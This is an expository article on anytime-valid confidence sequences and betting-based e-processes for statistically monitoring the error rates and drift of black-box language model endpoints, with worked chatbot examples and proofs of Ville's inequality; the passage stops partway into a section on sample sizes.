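# Anytime-valid confidence sequences for monitoring black-box model outputs at runtime

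## What is monitored, and why repeated looks mislead

A confidence sequence is an interval estimate of an unknown quantity, such as the share of a language model's answers that contain an error, updated after every observation. With a stated probability, often 95%, every interval in the sequence contains the true value. Someone watching the data arrive can therefore check the latest interval at any time and act on it. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace the idea at least to 1967 work by the statisticians Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins. Online businesses adopted it in the 2010s to compare versions of their web pages, and researchers now apply it to AI systems that an outsider can observe only through their outputs.

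### The monitoring setting

An observer of a black-box model can see only its inputs and outputs, not its weights or internal states. Most customers of commercial language models are in this position, since they send a prompt to an endpoint (an address on the provider's servers) and get text back. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), providers may change the software or hardware behind an endpoint for performance reasons, or alter the model itself to block new jailbreaks (prompts that get round its safety rules). Many sell "version-pinned" endpoints, which are supposed to serve the same model every time, but users have no practical way to check.

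Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes how to turn such a stream of text into data for statistical analysis. Each completed interaction consists of a prompt, a response and any feedback from a user or a tool. The monitor, who may be a person or a program, gives each interaction a single numerical score, such as 1 if the answer contradicts a reference and 0 if it doesn't. The analysis then uses only the sequence of scores and a requirement on their average.

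Suppose a shop's chatbot answers questions about the returns policy. The shop compares each answer with the written policy and tolerates contradictions in at most 5% of answers. Nobody knows the true contradiction rate. If, say, 28 of the first 400 answers (7%) contradicted the policy, the monitor has to either raise an alarm or wait for more answers. Xie lists recalibration, an audit, human review and suspension of a single feature among the possible responses to an alarm, so a mistaken alarm can create substantial unnecessary work.

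What "the average" refers to depends on how the prompts arrive. If someone sends one prompt over and over to an unchanging model with the same settings, and no answer feeds into the next, the answers are independent draws from one distribution and the true average is one fixed number. A deployed chatbot is messier. Xie warns that users adapt to earlier answers, that the documents the system retrieves change, and that tools create feedback loops, so the scores depend on one another and the rate itself may move. Howard and colleagues allow for this in their definitions. Their target after $t$ observations is

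$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbb{E}[X_i \mid \text{everything observed before } i],$$

where $X_i$ is the $i$-th score: the average, so far, of what one should have expected each score to be just before it arrived. This requires neither independence nor a constant rate. It does mean that, for a chatbot that is getting worse, the interval describes the average since monitoring began and may lag well behind today's rate.

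### Three senses of consistency

People who ask whether a model is "consistent" can mean quite different things, and the monitor has to know which before choosing a score.

A monitor can track agreement among repeated answers. For example, a pharmacist might ask a model the same question about a drug combination 200 times and score 1 for each answer that differs from a reference answer. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same setup with a different score. Its procedure samples repeated outputs from one prompt, scores 1 for each hallucination (invented content), and stops once the interval for the hallucination rate lies entirely above or below a permitted maximum.

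Monitoring can also check whether two model versions are the same. A company that built a product on an endpoint in March may want to know in June whether the same model is still answering, so it sends the same prompts again and compares the outputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) cites earlier work in which the accuracy, formatting and safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted measurably over several months. The paper's system sends one fixed set of prompts to every endpoint and adds up the evidence of change as it comes in. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method called B3IT, which searches for prompts at which two or more possible next tokens (words or word fragments) are almost tied, because even a tiny change in the model can then change the output. B3IT was tested on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models from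 34 providers.

The last meaning is that observations agree with a stated model, which here is a written description of probabilities, not a neural network. Suppose the developer of a tutoring program states that it picks each of six exercise types with equal probability, regardless of earlier choices. The monitor records the choices and tests them against the stated probability of one in six for each type.

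A system can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. If a model gives the same wrong answer 200 times, its repeated answers agree perfectly. If an update then corrects that answer, the two versions no longer match, though most users would welcome the change. So "the model is consistent" is too vague to test. Monitoring requires a null hypothesis, a precise claim that the data might refute, such as that at most 5% of the pharmacist's answers depart from the reference, that the March and June outputs have the same distribution, or that each exercise type has probability one sixth.

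### One interval, read once

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is the product of a recipe. Choose a sample size $n$ in advance, collect $n$ scores, compute two endpoints. If many people followed the recipe on fresh data, at least 95% of them would end up with an interval that contains the true value. For a rate, the common textbook version is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n},$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate; it reaches 95% approximately, when $n$ is large. For the shop's 28 contradictions in 400 answers it gives an interval from 4.5% to 9.5%. The limit of 5% lies inside, so the data don't settle whether the chatbot meets the requirement.

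The 95% applies to the whole procedure, including the sample size. A shop owner who gets an inconclusive interval at 400 answers will naturally look again at 500, then at 600, and raise the alarm at the first interval that lies above 5%, but this is a different procedure with a different error rate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) makes the same point about experiments on the internals of neural networks, where researchers look at their results after 100, 500 or 1,000 runs and then decide whether to continue. Although these experiments are not black-box, the same statistics apply because they use only a bounded score and its mean. According to the paper, the standard sample-size formula helps with planning but does not justify checking repeatedly and stopping when the result looks favourable.

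### How fast the errors add up

A false alarm is an alarm that the monitor raises when the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the shop tests a fresh batch of answers every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the batches are independent, the chance of no false alarms in twenty weeks is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36. The shop therefore has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in twenty weeks, and a 93% chance within a year. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a documentation page for a Python package that estimates and monitors the performance of AI systems, gives the general formula, $1-(1-\alpha)^t$ for $t$ tests at level $\alpha$, and calls this repeated testing "peeking". The formula assumes that every test has the full error rate $\alpha$, but a chatbot well inside its limit would set off fewer alarms.

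Most monitors recompute the interval on all the answers collected so far, so consecutive looks share most of their data. A test on 600 answers largely repeats the test on 500. Because the errors overlap, the chance of at least one false positive grows more slowly than it would if each look used only new answers. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives figures that Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 for tests at the 5% level with equally spaced looks: the chance is 14.2% after 5 looks, 37.4% after 100 and 53.0% after 1,000.

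*Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) gives a longer list for the organisers of medical trials. The list applies to two-sided tests on a normally distributed outcome with known variance, though Pocock adds that other kinds of outcome behave much the same. The table compares some of these values with those for independent batches, which follow from the formula above.

| Tests at the 5% level | At least one false alarm, independent batches | At least one false alarm, one accumulating sample (Pocock) |
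|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 53% |

The values in the right-hand column rise slowly towards 1, which is Pocock's final entry, for an unlimited number of looks. This follows from a theorem called the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that the distance between a running total and its expected value, measured in standard errors, will eventually exceed any fixed threshold, including 1.96. A monitor that kept testing a true null hypothesis forever with ordinary 95% intervals would therefore be certain to reject it at some point.

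Repeated looks produce a few less false alarms with scores of 0 and 1 than with Pocock's normal outcome, at least early on. Armitage and his co-authors covered this case too, and a blogger rebuilt their table by simulation in Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (2014). The program tossed a fair coin, tested for fairness after every toss, and repeated this 10,000 times for each setting. It had wrongly rejected fairness in about 17% of runs by 50 tosses, 23% by 100, and 26% by 150, which is about five times the nominal 5%. With a normal outcome, the figures are 32% for 50 looks and 37% for 100. Much of the gap arises because counts are coarse. Even five heads in a row are not extreme enough to reject at the 5% level, so the first five looks can't produce a false alarm, and many later tests have a true error rate somewhat below 5%.

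The problem also occurs at the scale of a modern survey. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) reports a simulation in which respondents choose between two profiles at random, so no attribute has any effect. Testing after every tenth respondent, from the 100th to the 2,500th, gives 241 looks. Ordinary p-values severely inflated the false positive rate, while anytime-valid p-values kept it below 5%.

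Medical statisticians long ago addressed the problem of repeated looks by making each test stricter. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson’s 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that ten unadjusted looks raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings the total back to 5%. Pocock recommended a similar threshold of 1% for up to ten looks. This approach requires fixing the number of looks beforehand, which suits a trial with a target number of patients and a committee that meets twice a year, but suits a chatbot poorly because nobody knows which answer will be the last. A later refinement, alpha spending, lets the number and timing of looks change along the way, but *Sequential Analysis* cautions that the decision to take a look must not depend on the data. One would want a monitor to check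 more often once the answers start to look odd, but doing so breaks that condition.

### For each sample size, or for all of them at once

The way out is to ask for a stronger guarantee. Write $\theta$ for the true value, $\mathrm{CI}_n$ for the interval after $n$ scores, and $\alpha$ for the error probability that the monitor is willing to accept, say 0.05. An ordinary confidence interval satisfies

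$$\text{for each } n:\quad \mathbb{P}(\theta \in \mathrm{CI}_n) \ge 1-\alpha,$$

while a confidence sequence satisfies

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{for all } n \text{ at once}:\ \theta \in \mathrm{CI}_n) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If the true value drifts, $\theta$ becomes the running average $\mu_n$ introduced above. The two lines differ only in where "for each" or "for all" stands, which is easy to miss. Suppose a thousand shops each have a chatbot and a monitor that updates an interval every evening. With ordinary intervals, about 950 of the shops have a correct interval on any given evening, but the 50 or so in error can change from evening to evening. If Pocock's figures carry over, some 370 shops will have had a wrong interval at least once after 100 evenings, and one can be enough to mislead a shop that acts on the first alarming interval. With a confidence sequence, we should expect at least 950 of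 the thousand shops never to have a wrong interval, however long they keep monitoring.

The moment when a monitor acts is a stopping time if the monitor can identify it from the data seen so far. "The first answer after which the whole interval lies above 5%" is a stopping time, and so is "answer number 1,000, or the third contradiction in a row, whichever comes first". "The last answer before the chatbot got worse" isn't, because only later data could identify it. A procedure is anytime-valid if its error guarantee holds at every stopping time, including one that nobody planned. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this property to let the number of benchmark questions given to a new model depend on the strength of the evidence so far.

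Howard and colleagues prove that covering the truth at all $n$ at once is equivalent to covering it at every stopping time. The guarantee also holds at times chosen with hindsight, which is more than a live monitor needs. An auditor can therefore pick the most damning interval from last year's log, and the chance that it misses the truth is still at most $\alpha$.

These intervals have several names. *Always Valid Inference* (Johari and Pekelis, 2015) uses the term "always valid" and addresses the problem of repeated looks in A/B tests, experiments that show two versions of a web page to different visitors. The people running these tests watched p-values on a live dashboard and stopped when they liked the results. Some machine-learning papers write "anytime confidence intervals", and an older statistical literature uses "repeated confidence intervals", mostly for a limited number of looks.

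The shop raises the alarm when the whole interval lies above 5%, declares the requirement met when the whole interval lies at or below 5%, and otherwise remains undecided and keeps sampling. If the true rate stays at 5% or less, an alarm can go off only when the interval fails to contain the true rate, so the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's whole life is at most $\alpha$.

The definition limits only the probability of error, so an interval from 0% to 100% after every answer would satisfy it but be uninformative. Useful confidence sequences must also narrow as scores accumulate, though they are wider than ordinary intervals on the same data. Many are built from an e-process, a running measure of evidence against the null hypothesis. If that hypothesis is true, the e-process has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time.

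## The proof that a decision can be read at any point

The proof that repeated looks do no harm treats the monitor as a gambler who suspects that the shop's chatbot contradicts the returns policy in more than 5% of its answers. The null hypothesis is that the rate is at most 5%. Before each answer, she places a bet that would bring no profit on average if the null hypothesis were true. If she gets rich anyway, either she has been very lucky or the null hypothesis is false, and a short calculation limits how often luck alone can make her rich.

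### Betting against the 5% limit

The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Before each answer she announces a payoff for every possible score, and once the answer is scored, her wealth is multiplied by the payoff for that score. No payoff may be negative, and the expected payoff must be at most 1 under the null hypothesis. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) calls payoffs that meet these conditions a fair bet.

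For scores between 0 and 1, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, use the payoff

$$1+\lambda\,(X-m),$$

where $X$ is the score, $m$ is the rate under attack and $\lambda$ is the stake. The shop's limit gives $m = 0.05$. With a stake of 5, a contradiction ($X=1$) multiplies the bettor's wealth by $1+5(1-0.05)=5.75$, and any other answer ($X=0$) multiplies it by $1-5(0.05)=0.75$. If the true rate is $p$, the expected payoff is $1+5(p-0.05)$. That is exactly 1 at a rate of 5%, 0.9 at 3%, and 1.25 at 10%, so the bet is fair whenever the shop's requirement holds and favourable when it fails.

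The stake $\lambda$ sets the fraction of her wealth that the bettor risks on each answer. At $\lambda = 5$ she risks a quarter of it. At $\lambda = 20$ she would risk all of it, and a single clean answer would leave her with nothing to bet from then on. Any stake from 0 to 20 keeps the payoffs non-negative.

Her wealth after $t$ answers is the product of the payoffs so far,

$$W_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(1+\lambda_i(X_i-m)\bigr),$$

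and she raises the alarm as soon as it reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 20 for $\alpha = 0.05$. Here is one possible run, with contradictions at the 2nd, 6th and 10th answers:

| Answer | Contradiction? | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 0.75 |
| 2 | yes | 4.31 |
| 3 | no | 3.23 |
| 4 | no | 2.43 |
| 5 | no | 1.82 |
| 6 | yes | 10.46 |
| 7 | no | 7.85 |
| 8 | no | 5.88 |
| 9 | no | 4.41 |
| 10 | yes | 25.38 |

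With a constant stake, current wealth depends only on how many answers so far were contradictions and how many were not. Three contradictions among ten answers always give $5.75^3\times0.75^7\approx25.4$, which is enough for an alarm. If the third contradiction comes on the 11th answer instead, wealth reaches only 19.0 and the betting continues. A fourth contradiction would then raise the alarm if it came by the 17th answer, and a fifth would if it came by the 24th. Two contradictions are enough if they come within the first three answers.

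The verdict still depends on the order of events. Suppose the run in the table continues with a clean answer. Wealth drops to 19.0, the same as for a monitor whose third contradiction came at answer 11. But the first monitor has already raised an alarm, and that alarm remains valid after the drop.

### Ville's inequality

Under the null hypothesis, whatever has happened so far, the bettor can't expect the next answer to make her richer:

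$$\mathbb{E}[W_t\mid \text{everything observed before } t]\le W_{t-1}.$$

Probabilists call a process with this property a supermartingale, or a martingale if the two sides are always equal. The bettor's wealth is a martingale if the chatbot's error rate is exactly 5%, and a supermartingale if the rate is lower. A non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 is also called a "test supermartingale".

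Chaining the inequality from the first answer to the $n$-th gives $\mathbb{E}[W_n]\le1$ for any fixed $n$. A non-negative quantity with an average of at most 1 can't reach 20 more than one time in twenty, because those cases alone would push the average above 1. This is Markov's inequality, and it covers a bettor who looks at her wealth once, at a time fixed beforehand. Ville's inequality gives the same bound for all times together:

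$$\mathbb{P}\Bigl(W_t\ge \tfrac1\alpha \text{ for some } t\Bigr)\le\alpha .$$

The proof uses a second bettor who copies every bet until the first bettor's wealth reaches $1/\alpha$, then stops and keeps the money. Stopping is the same as staking 0 in every later round, which is a fair bet with a payoff of exactly 1. The second bettor's wealth $V_t$ is therefore also a product of fair bets, so $\mathbb{E}[V_n]\le1$ for every $n$.

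For any fixed $n$, if the bettor's wealth reached $1/\alpha$ by time $n$, the twin holds at least $1/\alpha$ at time $n$, even if the bettor has since lost everything. By Markov's inequality, the twin holds that much with probability at most $\alpha$, so the probability that the bettor reached $1/\alpha$ by time $n$ is also at most $\alpha$. This bound holds for every $n$, so the probability that she ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$.

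The twin lets us replace a question about a whole path with a question about one number, her wealth at time $n$, which we can answer with an ordinary average. The more general fact behind this argument is the optional stopping theorem, which states that the expected value of a test supermartingale is at most 1 at every stopping time, with no restriction on the stopping rule (Ramdas and Wang, 2024, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*).

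They add that the decision can be read at any point because the bettor's wealth is never allowed to go negative. A gambler with unlimited credit could bet 1 on a fair coin, double the bet after each loss, and stop at the first win. She would be certain to finish 1 ahead, although every bet was fair. A bettor who can't go into debt will be unable to place the next bet after enough losses in a row.

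The actual risk of a false alarm is usually below the 5% bound. For a chatbot with a rate of exactly 5% and independent answers, the binomial formula gives a false-alarm probability of about 1.6% over the first ten answers. The risk grows as monitoring continues but can never pass 5%. Some of the gap comes from overshoot. Wealth tends to jump past 20, to 25.4 in the table, and each such jump uses up more of the average wealth than the proof requires. According to Ramdas and Wang, the inequality becomes an equality for certain continuous-time processes, which can't jump over the threshold.

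When wealth is below the alarm level, a conditional form of the inequality limits the chance that it will ever reach that level under the null hypothesis. After the ninth answer in the table, wealth is 4.41, so the probability of ever reaching 20 under the null is at most 4.41/20, or about 22%. Someone deciding today whether to pay for more checks can use that figure.

### Why nobody needs to know the stopping plan

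With ordinary p-values, the same data can be significant or not depending on when the experimenter planned to stop. Ramdas and Wang give the example of a scientist who inherits a record of eight coin tosses, all heads except the third. If the plan was to toss eight times, the p-value for a fair coin is 0.035. If the plan was to toss until five heads came in a row, it is 0.078. The scientist can't tell which p-value applies without knowing the plan, and the original experimenter may not have had one.

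A bettor's wealth doesn't have this problem. Suppose she bets on heads having a probability of 80%, so that each head multiplies her wealth by 1.6 and each tail by 0.4. After the eight tosses she holds about 10.7 times her starting wealth, regardless of the plan. Ramdas and Wang describe an e-value (the value of a bet like hers) as the return on a bet placed in advance, and the reciprocal of a p-value as the return on the best bet one could have picked afterwards.

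The same reasoning lets one person take over monitoring from another. If the shop's first monitor leaves after the ninth answer with a wealth of 4.41, an auditor can continue multiplying from 4.41 with new stakes. Ramdas and Wang prove that the combined process is still valid, even if the auditor devised his bets after studying the first nine answers, or carried on only because they looked promising. He must test the same null hypothesis and bet only on answers still to come.

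The log has to be complete. If someone deletes the first few clean answers, or runs the chatbot several times and submits the worst batch, wealth grows for reasons unrelated to the contradiction rate. No method that relies only on the reported data can correct for that.

### From one bet to a confidence sequence

So far the bettor has bet against only one rate, 5%. To get a confidence sequence, she bets against every candidate rate $m$ between 0 and 1, using a separate account for each that starts with a wealth of 1. Every new answer updates all the accounts. Once an account reaches 20, she eliminates its rate. The remaining rates form the confidence set. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas give a general form of this procedure, in which any suitable supermartingale can replace the bets.

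Running infinitely many tests does not inflate the error probability, because the confidence set is wrong only if the bettor rejects the true rate, and only one account bets against that rate. Ville's inequality, applied to that account, limits the probability that the bettor ever rejects the true rate to $\alpha$. The other accounts bet against false values, so rejecting those values is not an error.

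The earlier example extends naturally. A stake of 5 against a rate of 5% is a quarter of the largest stake allowed, $1/m = 20$. Suppose the bettor follows the same policy everywhere and stakes $\lambda = 1/(4m)$ against each rate $m$. A clean answer then multiplies every account by 0.75. A contradiction multiplies the account for rate $m$ by

$$1+\frac{1-m}{4m}=0.75+\frac{1}{4m},$$

which is large when $m$ is small, since a contradiction would be a surprise under a low rate. The table shows five of the accounts, first after a single answer that is a contradiction, then after the ten answers of the earlier run.

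| Candidate rate | Stake | Wealth after one contradiction | Wealth after the ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 25.75 | 2,279 |
| 2% | 12.5 | 13.25 | 311 |
| 5% | 5 | 5.75 | 25.4 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4.6 |
| 30% | 0.83 | 1.58 | 0.5 |

After the one contradiction, the account for 1% has passed 20, but the account for 2% hasn't. Solving $0.75+1/(4m)=20$ gives a boundary of 1/77, or about 1.3%, so the confidence set runs from 1.3% to 100%. If the first answer had been clean, every account would have fallen to 0.75 and the set would still run from 0% to 100%.

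In the ten-answer run, the lower limit is 0% after the first answer, 1.0% after the second, 3.5% after the sixth and 5.5% after the tenth. It never falls, because a rate stays excluded once its account has reached 20. The entire interval lies above 5% for the first time at the tenth answer. The single bet against 5% also reaches 20 at that answer, because the interval excludes 5% exactly when that bet's account reaches 20.

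The bets in these accounts are all on contradictions, so they can only raise the lower limit. Lowering the upper limit requires bets on clean answers too. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas divide the starting money between the two kinds of bet and call the result the hedged capital process. If each kind gets half, its share must grow 40-fold to reach 20, and the run in the table would no longer set off an alarm at the tenth answer. A shop that wants only alarms can keep all its money in bets on contradictions.

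Showing that a chatbot's rate of bad answers is below 5% also takes much longer than showing that it is above 5%. Most answers would be clean even at a rate of 5%, so a bet on a clean answer earns little. Even a bettor who stakes nearly everything on clean answers gains only about 5.3% from each one. Starting with half the money, she needs 72 clean answers in a row to conclude that the rate is below 5%.

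In practice, a computer checks a fine grid of candidate rates or solves for the two end points. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* applies the same procedure to benchmark scores, where the candidates are possible average scores for a new model over a fixed set of questions. The evaluator also chooses which question to ask next. The paper's querying rule picks questions to speed up the slower-growing of the two accounts at the interval's current end points. An evaluator who almost never asks some of the questions has to make small bets, because an answer to a rare question carries a large weight and could otherwise drive wealth below zero. In the experiments, picking questions uniformly at random sometimes did better than the more elaborate rules.

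### Choosing the stake

The proof of Ville's inequality requires only that the stakes keep the bets fair and that the bettor fixes each stake before she sees the answer. A badly chosen stake therefore can't cause more false alarms than $\alpha$ allows, but it can make the monitor slow to detect faults or cause it to miss some faults entirely.

Suppose a bettor tests the 5% limit on the 400 answers from the start of this account, 28 of which were contradictions. With a constant stake of 5, if she hadn't raised the alarm early on, she would end with $5.75^{28}\times0.75^{372}$, which is less than $10^{-25}$. She would have almost no chance of recovering, even though 7% of the answers were contradictions. With a stake of 0.4, a contradiction multiplies her wealth by 1.38 and a clean answer by 0.98, so she would end with about 4.5. That is some evidence against the limit but not enough to raise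 the alarm, which agrees with the ordinary interval.

The expected payoff at a true rate of 7% is above 1 for both stakes, so why does one of them lead to ruin? Wealth is a product, and the long-run fate of a product depends on the average logarithm of its factors. With a stake of 5 this average is positive only if the true rate exceeds about 14%. Between 5% and 14%, the average payoff is favourable thanks to rare runs of luck that produce enormous wealth, while the typical bettor goes broke. The stake with the fastest long-run growth at a true rate $q$ is

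$$\lambda=\frac{q-m}{m(1-m)},$$

which comes to about 0.42 for a rate of 7% and 1.05 for 10%. It reaches 5 only for a rate of 28.75%. With this stake, the payoff equals the probability of the observed score at rate $q$ divided by its probability at rate $m$, a ratio that statisticians call the likelihood ratio. Betting with a stake of 5 therefore amounts to comparing the hypothesis "28.75%" with the hypothesis "5%".

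Of course, the bettor doesn't know $q$. One solution is to estimate it from past answers and let the stake follow the estimate. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call this a predictable plug-in, "predictable" because each stake depends only on what came before. Their recommended rule for the size of the stake is

$$\lambda_t=\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\alpha)}{\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}\;t\,\log(t+1)}},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}$ is an estimate of the variance of the scores from the first $t-1$ answers. A cap at one half or three quarters of the largest permitted stake prevents ruin. Against a rate of 5%, the rule starts with a stake of about 6.5, and after 400 answers with 28 contradictions it would be down to roughly 0.2. Early bets are bold because only a large deviation could show up so soon. Later on, the candidates still in dispute lie close to the truth, and small stakes separate them better.

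A bettor can also skip estimation and split her starting money equally over a grid of stakes. Her total wealth is then the average of the accounts, and an average of supermartingales is again a supermartingale, so Ville's inequality applies to the total. With ten stakes, the total is always at least a tenth of the best account. She may have to wait until that account reaches 200 instead of 20, but the delay is modest because a good account grows exponentially. Splitting the money can still miss an early alarm. With stakes of 1, 2, 5 and 10, the ten-answer run ends with a total of 12.8, below the threshold of 20, although stake 5 alone would have reached 25.4.

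Ramdas and Wang compare such strategies in a simulation with normally distributed data, a null hypothesis that the mean is 0, and a true mean of 0.3. The best strategy uses the true mean. Others fix the mean wrongly at 0.1, draw it at random for each observation, estimate it from past data, or average over a grid of values from 0 to 0.6. By 500 observations, the strategies that estimate or average had clearly overtaken those using the wrong guess or random draws, and their wealth was growing at nearly the same exponential rate as the best strategy's. The next section covers how many observations a given growth rate saves.

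### What the proof assumes

The proof makes only two assumptions about the data. Each score must lie between known bounds, here 0 and 1, because otherwise one extreme score could drive wealth below zero. Given everything observed so far, the expected value of the next score must also be at most 5%. The proof uses this second assumption once per answer.

The answers needn't be independent or follow the same distribution. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas point out that the guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees the bettor's stakes before each round and then picks any distribution with the required mean for the next score. For a chatbot, users may therefore adapt to earlier answers, and one answer may influence the next, as long as the chance of a contradiction is at most 5% at every step.

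"At any step" is a stronger requirement than many shops would write down. Suppose the chatbot answers 90 of every 100 questions perfectly but gets half of its answers wrong during a run of ten questions about a new promotion. Its average error rate is 5%, so a manager who cares about the average would say that the requirement holds, but the bettor's null hypothesis is false during the run. If the promotion comes first, her stake of 5 leads to an alarm within ten answers with a probability of about 95%. If it comes after 90 clean answers, her wealth has shrunk to about $6\times10^{-12}$, and even ten contradictions in a row wouldn't raise it to 20. So the monitor can raise an alarm that the manager thinks unjustified, or miss a serious fault that starts late.

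Waudby-Smith and Ramdas assume that the conditional mean is the same at every step, because a two-sided confidence sequence needs one fixed target. If the mean drifts, the one-sided lower limit still gives a weaker guarantee. As long as the mean never exceeds some level, the lower limit stays below that level at all times with probability at least 95%. The sequences by Howard and colleagues that track the running average are better suited to a drifting mean. When the mean is constant, Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting intervals are considerably narrower in simulations, especially for scores with low variance.

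### When a single bettor is powerless

The claim "at most 5%" is easy to bet against because one payoff can be fair for every rate it permits. Some other claims can't be tested this way. Suppose the developer of the tutoring program says only that it chooses exercise type A with some fixed probability and type B otherwise, regardless of earlier choices. A fair payoff must then have an expected value of at most 1 whatever that probability is. Since A might be almost certain, the payoff for A can't exceed 1, and the same reasoning applies to B. The bettor can therefore never gain anything, however odd the choices look.

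*Testing exchangeability* (2021) considers the broader claim that the data are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them has the same probability. It proves that any test supermartingale for this claim can only stay level or fall, so none can detect a violation. Yet a program that produced A, B, A, B, A, B, A would surely make an observer suspect one.

The solution is to use many bettors, one for each possible probability of A. They all bet that the program tends to alternate, using the same model: the first choice is A or B with equal probability, and each later choice differs from the one before with probability 90%. Each bettor's wealth is the probability of the observed choices under this model, divided by their probability under her version of the developer's claim. If her version is true, her wealth is a martingale. Since the true version is unknown, the monitor tracks only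 the poorest bettor. Whatever the true probability of A, the poorest bettor never has more than the bettor whose version is true, so the poorest bettor's wealth reaches 20 with probability at most 5%.

The poorest bettor is always the one whose probability best fits the observed frequencies. After six alternating choices, her wealth is $0.5\times0.9^5/0.5^6\approx18.9$. After the seventh, the lowest wealth is 31.7, which sets off the alarm.

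The wealth of the poorest bettor is an e-process but not a supermartingale. It is 0.5 after the first choice, and if the program picks A and B with equal probability, its expected value after the second is 0.925. Ramdas and Wang also define an e-process as one that, for each distribution the null hypothesis permits, never exceeds some test martingale. This is equivalent to the definition by expected values at stopping times, and the poorest bettor's wealth satisfies it directly. The method in *Testing exchangeability* follows this pattern, but averages over a family of models in which each outcome depends on the previous one, so it doesn't require a guess at the 90%.

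For any sequential test with a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$, one can define a process that is 0 until the test raises an alarm and $1/\alpha$ from then on. Its expected value at any stopping time is the probability of an alarm by that time, divided by $\alpha$, so it is at most 1. Ramdas and Wang conclude that one can obtain every such test by comparing an e-process with a threshold.

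For many monitoring problems, however, plain betting is enough. Kurečka and colleagues study models that specify a set of permitted probabilities for the next observation after every possible history. The true probability can be any member of that set at each step. If each set is a convex polytope (a region with finitely many corners, such as an interval), then for every valid monitor there is a betting monitor that raises the alarm no later on any sequence of observations. This result covers the claim "at most 5% at every step", but not the tutoring developer's claim, which ties all the steps to one unknown probability, so that a violation can be detected only by comparing steps.

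One of their examples is an agent that moves left or right along a line of cells. In the model, a move to the right succeeds with probability between 65% and 85%. A bet that pays 1.1 on success and 0.4 on failure is fair for this model, since its expected payoff is at most $0.85\times1.1+0.15\times0.4=0.995$. In reality, a wind blows to the right and the move succeeds 95% of the time. This raises the expected payoff to 1.065, and the bettor's wealth grows in the long run.

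### Where the ideas came from

Jean Ville proved the inequality in his 1939 thesis. According to the history in Ramdas and Wang, he wanted to expose flaws in Richard von Mises's theory of randomness, which was based on how frequencies behave in infinite sequences. Ville showed that for any event of probability zero, there is a betting strategy that never goes into debt and whose wealth grows to infinity if the event occurs. His work made martingales central to probability theory.

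Abraham Wald founded sequential analysis in the 1940s and published its landmark paper in 1945. His sequential probability ratio test multiplies likelihood ratios, as a bettor multiplies payoffs, and stops at an upper threshold to reject the null hypothesis or at a lower one to accept it. Wald wanted the best single stopping rule for given error rates, and he found it for two precisely specified hypotheses. He wasn't trying to provide a guarantee for someone who stops by another rule or by none.

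Darling and Robbins took that step in 1967 with their confidence sequences. Robbins then linked these to tests of power one, which eventually detect every violation they cover. He averaged over many possible alternatives, much as the bettor with a grid of stakes does, but he still sought a test or an interval at a chosen error level. The newer literature treats the running wealth itself as the measure of evidence, whether or not anyone compares it with a threshold.

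Glenn Shafer argued for that reading in an article that circulated from 2019 and was published in 2021. He proposed that scientists report the result of a bet instead of a p-value and judge a betting strategy by the expected logarithm of its wealth, a criterion John Kelly introduced for gamblers in 1956. Several groups were working on similar ideas under different names, and in 2020 five of the researchers, including Shafer, Ramdas and Wang, agreed on the term "e-value".

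Waudby-Smith and Ramdas applied the approach to bounded scores with an unknown mean, the kind that a monitor of a black-box model collects. They also proved that every test martingale for the claim that the conditional mean equals $m$ is a product of payoffs of the form $1+\lambda_i(X_i-m)$. Two monitors that use test martingales for this claim can therefore differ only in their stakes $\lambda_i$.

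## How many samples a decision takes

Suppose the shop's chatbot has contradicted the policy in 50 of 1,000 answers. The textbook interval for its error rate is 5% plus or minus 1.35 percentage points, but a monitor who has checked the results after every answer needs a wider one. The simplest confidence sequence is seven times as wide, and a good one is about twice as wide.

### Sharing the error among the looks

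For a sample of fixed size $n$ with scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the interval

$$\hat p \pm \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.05$ the half-width is 0.136 for 100 answers and 0.043 for 1,000. Unlike the textbook interval, this interval is valid at every sample size without approximation. It is wide because its width is set for the worst case, a rate near 50%, regardless of how much the scores vary.

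The easiest way to extend it to repeated looks is to treat every look as a separate test and divide the error probability among them. Asiaee uses this method as a baseline, with look number $n$ receiving

$$\alpha_n=\frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2n^2}.$$

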